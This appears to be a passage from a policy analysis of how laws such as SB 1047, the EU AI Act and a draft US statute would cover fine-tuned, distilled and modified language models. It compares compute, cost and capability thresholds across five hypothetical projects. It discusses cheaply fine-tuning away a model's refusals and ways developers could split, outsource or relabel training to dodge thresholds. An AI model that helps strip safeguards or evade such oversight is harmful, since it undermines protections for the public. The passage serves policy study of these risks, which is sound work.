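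The 15% comes from a scaling law for pretraining in the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, not from an experiment with fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so they look for a 2% drop to be confident of a real improvement. They assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. The compute must then grow by a factor of

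0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies the Chinchilla law to the whole loss, including a floor that no amount of compute removes. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, that floor is 1.69, out of a total of about 1.94 for the Chinchilla model. To lower the total by 2%, the part above the floor must fall by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the original compute. 15% is much too low by this measure, though it may be much too high as a guide to narrow abilities, since a few dollars' worth of good examples can greatly improve a model's mathematics.

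Pistillo and Villalobos also make a mistake in their example. They write that a 15% rule would bring models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the American threshold. Adding 15% to such a model gives 1.7 × 10^25, about a sixth of the threshold. The smallest model that an extra 15% could lift over the line has

10^26 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

They may have been thinking of 15% of 10^26, which is 1.5 × 10^25, but that is an amount of fine-tuning, not the size of a base model. The error does little to weaken their argument that few developers would be affected, because even fewer had models so close to the threshold.

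For the base model in the example, 15% is 3 × 10^25 operations ($30 million), which happens to match SB 1047's compute test. The $40 million and $80 million projects would count and the $15 million one would not. But this base model is already above 10^26, so counting more compute can't change whether it is covered. Their further suggestion that crossing 15% should trigger a report would still matter, but they don't specify who would file the report when the fine-tuner and the original developer are different companies.

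Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the $40 million project into two $20 million runs. This works only if regulators always compare the total with the original model. Suppose a developer runs five rounds of fine-tuning, each using 14% of all the compute spent on the model so far. Each round stays below 15% of the previous version's compute, yet total compute grows to about 1.9 times the original (1.14^5). Against the original model, the developer crosses the 15% threshold in the second round, when the added compute reaches 30%.

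They leave open whose runs regulators should add together. If regulators add only one developer's runs, unrelated companies can each contribute 14% and pass the model on. If regulators add everyone's, the veterinary firm could download a heavily modified version, spend $4,200 on it, and become responsible for a total it knew nothing about. Adding the runs of one developer and its partners seems better than either, although it still lets unrelated companies build on each other's work.

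For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold, so the $6 million project might count as 6 × 10^25 operations, still short of 10^26. But their examples range from distilled models that matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, to a model called MiniMA, which took one-fiftieth of the compute. Depending on the example a regulator chose, the $6 million project could count as anything from 1.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 operations.

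### Criteria other than compute

A good criterion would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and avoid covering too many people, according to Williams and colleagues. None of the criteria they compare does all of this. Here is how some of them would apply to the five projects:

| Criterion | Projects covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue or staff | Any, if a large company does it | Poor guide to risk |
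| Control over the weights | All five | Singles out open models; misses fine-tuning through an API |
| Change to safeguards | The $1,000 project, and any other that alters refusals | Misses new abilities |
| Compute used | Only the larger projects | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
| Training data about weapons | Any that uses such data | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Any that makes the model much more capable | Someone has to test the model after training |

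Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that combines several of these. A downstream developer would have duties only if the base model was already regulated and the developer either significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had some other reason to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute.

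For heavy use, they suggest that coverage start at perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the rules. If that threshold is 10^26 operations, 10% of it costs $10 million, so the three largest projects would probably be covered. Coverage of the $6 million project would depend on whether the smaller model had kept its refusals and what its developer had reason to expect. The $1,000 project would be covered because its developer removed the safeguards on purpose, so the sketch matches the danger better than any of the rules in the first table.

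The developer would have to register, then show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk, perhaps by restricting who could use the model. Regulators could waive these duties if the original developer had shown that the base model was harmless even without safeguards. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss might qualify as this kind of evidence.

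Someone who wants to write malware won't register, but the rule would work better against people who openly publish models without refusals and companies that sell them. It also gives careless developers a reason not to test their models. If the veterinary firm never checks whether its version still refuses dangerous requests, it hasn't knowingly altered anything.

Williams and colleagues compare modified models to modified aircraft. A company that wants to change a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe, and authorities may require a new certificate for an extensive redesign. Minor changes get lighter treatment. The comparison supports judging a modification by its effects, since a cheap change to flight-control software may matter more than an expensive new cabin. But an aviation authority deals with far fewer modifiers than an AI regulator would.

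They weigh three approaches to the problem:

- **Rules for original developers** keep the number of regulated companies small and build on tests that many already run. The regulator can't act directly against a reckless fine-tuner, however, and nervous companies may forbid useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely.
- **Rules for downstream developers** let the regulator act directly and tell well-meaning developers what to do. They also bring in a large and varied population, much of which can't afford to comply.
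- **Guidance and tort law**, the law that lets injured people sue, add few burdens. Companies can ignore guidance, and tort law acts only after someone has been hurt. Victims may also struggle to prove which developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and, whenever governments regulate original developers, including duties about modifications. They would add rules for downstream developers only if modified models still caused enough harm. That order makes sense for ordinary accidents, where regulators can learn from small harms. It is riskier for catastrophes, because regulators might not learn that downstream rules were needed until a catastrophe had happened.

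### Ball's draft statute

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, drafted a statute that defines anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned version (Ball, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). Under this definition, all five people in the example would be developers, including the one who spent $1,000.

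Few of these developers would have any obligations. A developer must publish a safety and security framework only if it and its affiliates have together spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. If such a company carried out the $1,000 project, it would have to explain in its framework which models the framework covered and why it left any out.

Another duty applies regardless of what the model cost. The developer of a language model designed primarily for children must publish a document describing how the model is supposed to behave. Someone who spent $1,000 fine-tuning the base model into a reading tutor for seven-year-olds would have to publish one. A law can therefore cover cheap fine-tuning by tying a duty to the model's purpose, although this works best when the developer advertises that purpose.

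The definition could matter more in court. Ball would have courts consider how a model was distributed and who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that has published its weights usually has little control over a stranger's copy, so a court would tend to focus on the fine-tuner. The draft creates no presumption either way, but its emphasis is nearly the opposite of SB 1047's, which made the original developer responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies. Ball's approach would make publishing weights less risky for companies, but victims could go uncompensated if the fine-tuner can't pay.

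### Splitting runs, stopping short and outsourcing

The developer with $40 million could avoid SB 1047's duties by stopping at $29 million, which might not make its model much worse. It could also arrange for another company to do half the work. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would treat the two companies as one if they acted in concert, but the state would have to prove that they had an agreement.

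The EU's limit grows with the base model's compute, so the developer with $80 million could also avoid the rule by choosing a base model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, for which the limit is $100 million. Alternatively, the European Commission's 30% tolerance for estimates might be enough to bring the project under the limit, because underestimating its compute by 25% would lower its share from 40% to 30%.

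The original RAISE Act counted only the cost of the final training run, so the $6 million project would not produce a frontier model if $1.5 million of that was spent generating the base model's answers.

SB 1047 defined a developer as the person who performed the training, so a company that paid a contractor to do the $40 million run could argue that the duties belonged to the contractor. Ball's definition would cover the company because it includes anyone who sets the training objectives and "performs or directs" the work. Williams and colleagues describe a similar workaround, in which an original developer sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune on data that the parent company is not allowed to use. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the project.

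The accounting rules proposed by Casper and colleagues would stop several of these tricks. Counting every technical cost would add the missing $1.5 million back to the distillation project's total, and treating partners as one developer would make a split run count as one. If either limit could trigger duties on its own, SB 1047's thresholds would cover the $15 million project. A cost limit also helps when a developer replaces compute with expensive examples written by human experts.

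Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the cost count any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a company close to the limit would have a reason to skip that work. The exemption could be abused, since a company $2 million over the limit might relabel $3 million of training as safety work. They would therefore require an itemised report with a justification that auditors could check. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded versions of a model, because this would let developers hide much of their spending.

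A regulator also needs a way to check the numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing an estimate based on chips and running time with one based on the model's size and data. It also covers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters to find undeclared runs. At $2.74 per chip per hour, $80 million rents about 13,500 chips for three months, which a cloud company would notice, but the $1,000 project needs only eight chips for less than two days.

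Better accounting makes it harder to disguise a large project as a small one, but it doesn't affect a project that really costs $1,000. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that regulators could require paperwork for only one of several similar models where separate paperwork would be redundant. They also suggest that rules against specific dangers might have to cover modified and distilled versions. Under this approach, the five developers could avoid writing five nearly identical reports, but a ban on releasing a model that helps people build weapons would apply to all of them.

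### Testing what the model can do

A capability-based test would ignore the budget and examine the modified model. Its design matters a great deal. If regulators look for improvement over the base model, the $1,000 project will probably be exempt, because removing refusals adds no new ability. If they look at what a user could get the modified model to do, the result depends on the base model:

| Project | Base model harmless without refusals | Base model dangerous without refusals |
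|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to remove safeguards | Passes | Fails |
| $6 million of distillation | Probably passes | Fails if the smaller model keeps the dangerous abilities but loses the refusals |
| $15 million, $40 million or $80 million of further training | Depends on what the training taught | Fails if the training weakened the refusals or taught new dangerous abilities |

Spending $15 million to fine-tune a model on hacking exercises could make it more dangerous than spending $80 million to fine-tune it on customer-service conversations. A capability test can detect this difference, while a spending threshold ranks the customer-service project as the greater risk.

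The right-hand column counts any remaining refusals in the developers' favor, which is reasonable if they keep their models private. If they publish the weights, the tester should remove the refusals before testing, because anyone else could do the same. The base model and every version that kept the dangerous abilities would then fail.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that capabilities are much harder to measure than compute and that developers generally can't measure them until training is over. Under a pure capability test, a company could spend $80 million before finding out that it had duties.

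California's review of its definitions may favour compute for this reason. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider how soon developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the rule is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test does badly on all three. Arnold and Bernardo, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute as a first filter and then test capabilities. For fine-tuning, the filter would have to count the base model's compute, because the fine-tuner's compute alone would be too small to trigger testing of the $1,000 project.

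Counting the base model's compute would send all five projects for testing, along with the veterinary firm's if it used the same model. The computing for the tests would be cheap. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so if the base model has 400 billion weights, answering 5,000 questions at 10,000 tokens each takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 4 × 10^19 operations,

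or $40 at the one-dollar rate. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real bill might be a few hundred dollars.

People would cost far more. Suppose two specialists in biology and hacking each spend four weeks on a model at $150 an hour. Their bill comes to

2 × 160 × $150 = $48,000.

That is 0.06% of the cost of the $80 million project and 0.8% of the cost of the $6 million one, which those developers could easily afford. But it is 48 times the cost of the $1,000 project and more than 11 times the cost of the veterinary firm's. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Testing each of them this way would cost $3.8 billion and occupy nearly 13,000 specialists for a year.

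It would cost less if the original developer paid for one full evaluation of the model with its refusals removed. The developer could also publish a set of 500 dangerous requests and the base model's refusal rate on them. The veterinary firm would run the same requests on its own version and compare the refusal rates, which would take an afternoon and a few dollars of computing. If its version still refused about as often and the firm had taught it nothing about weapons or hacking, the firm could stop there. It would need outside help only if the refusals had weakened and the original evaluation had found dangerous capabilities.

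This quick check would catch accidents like the veterinary firm's but not new abilities, so the three largest projects would still need proper evaluations. It would not help with the $1,000 project, whose developer already knows the refusals are gone.
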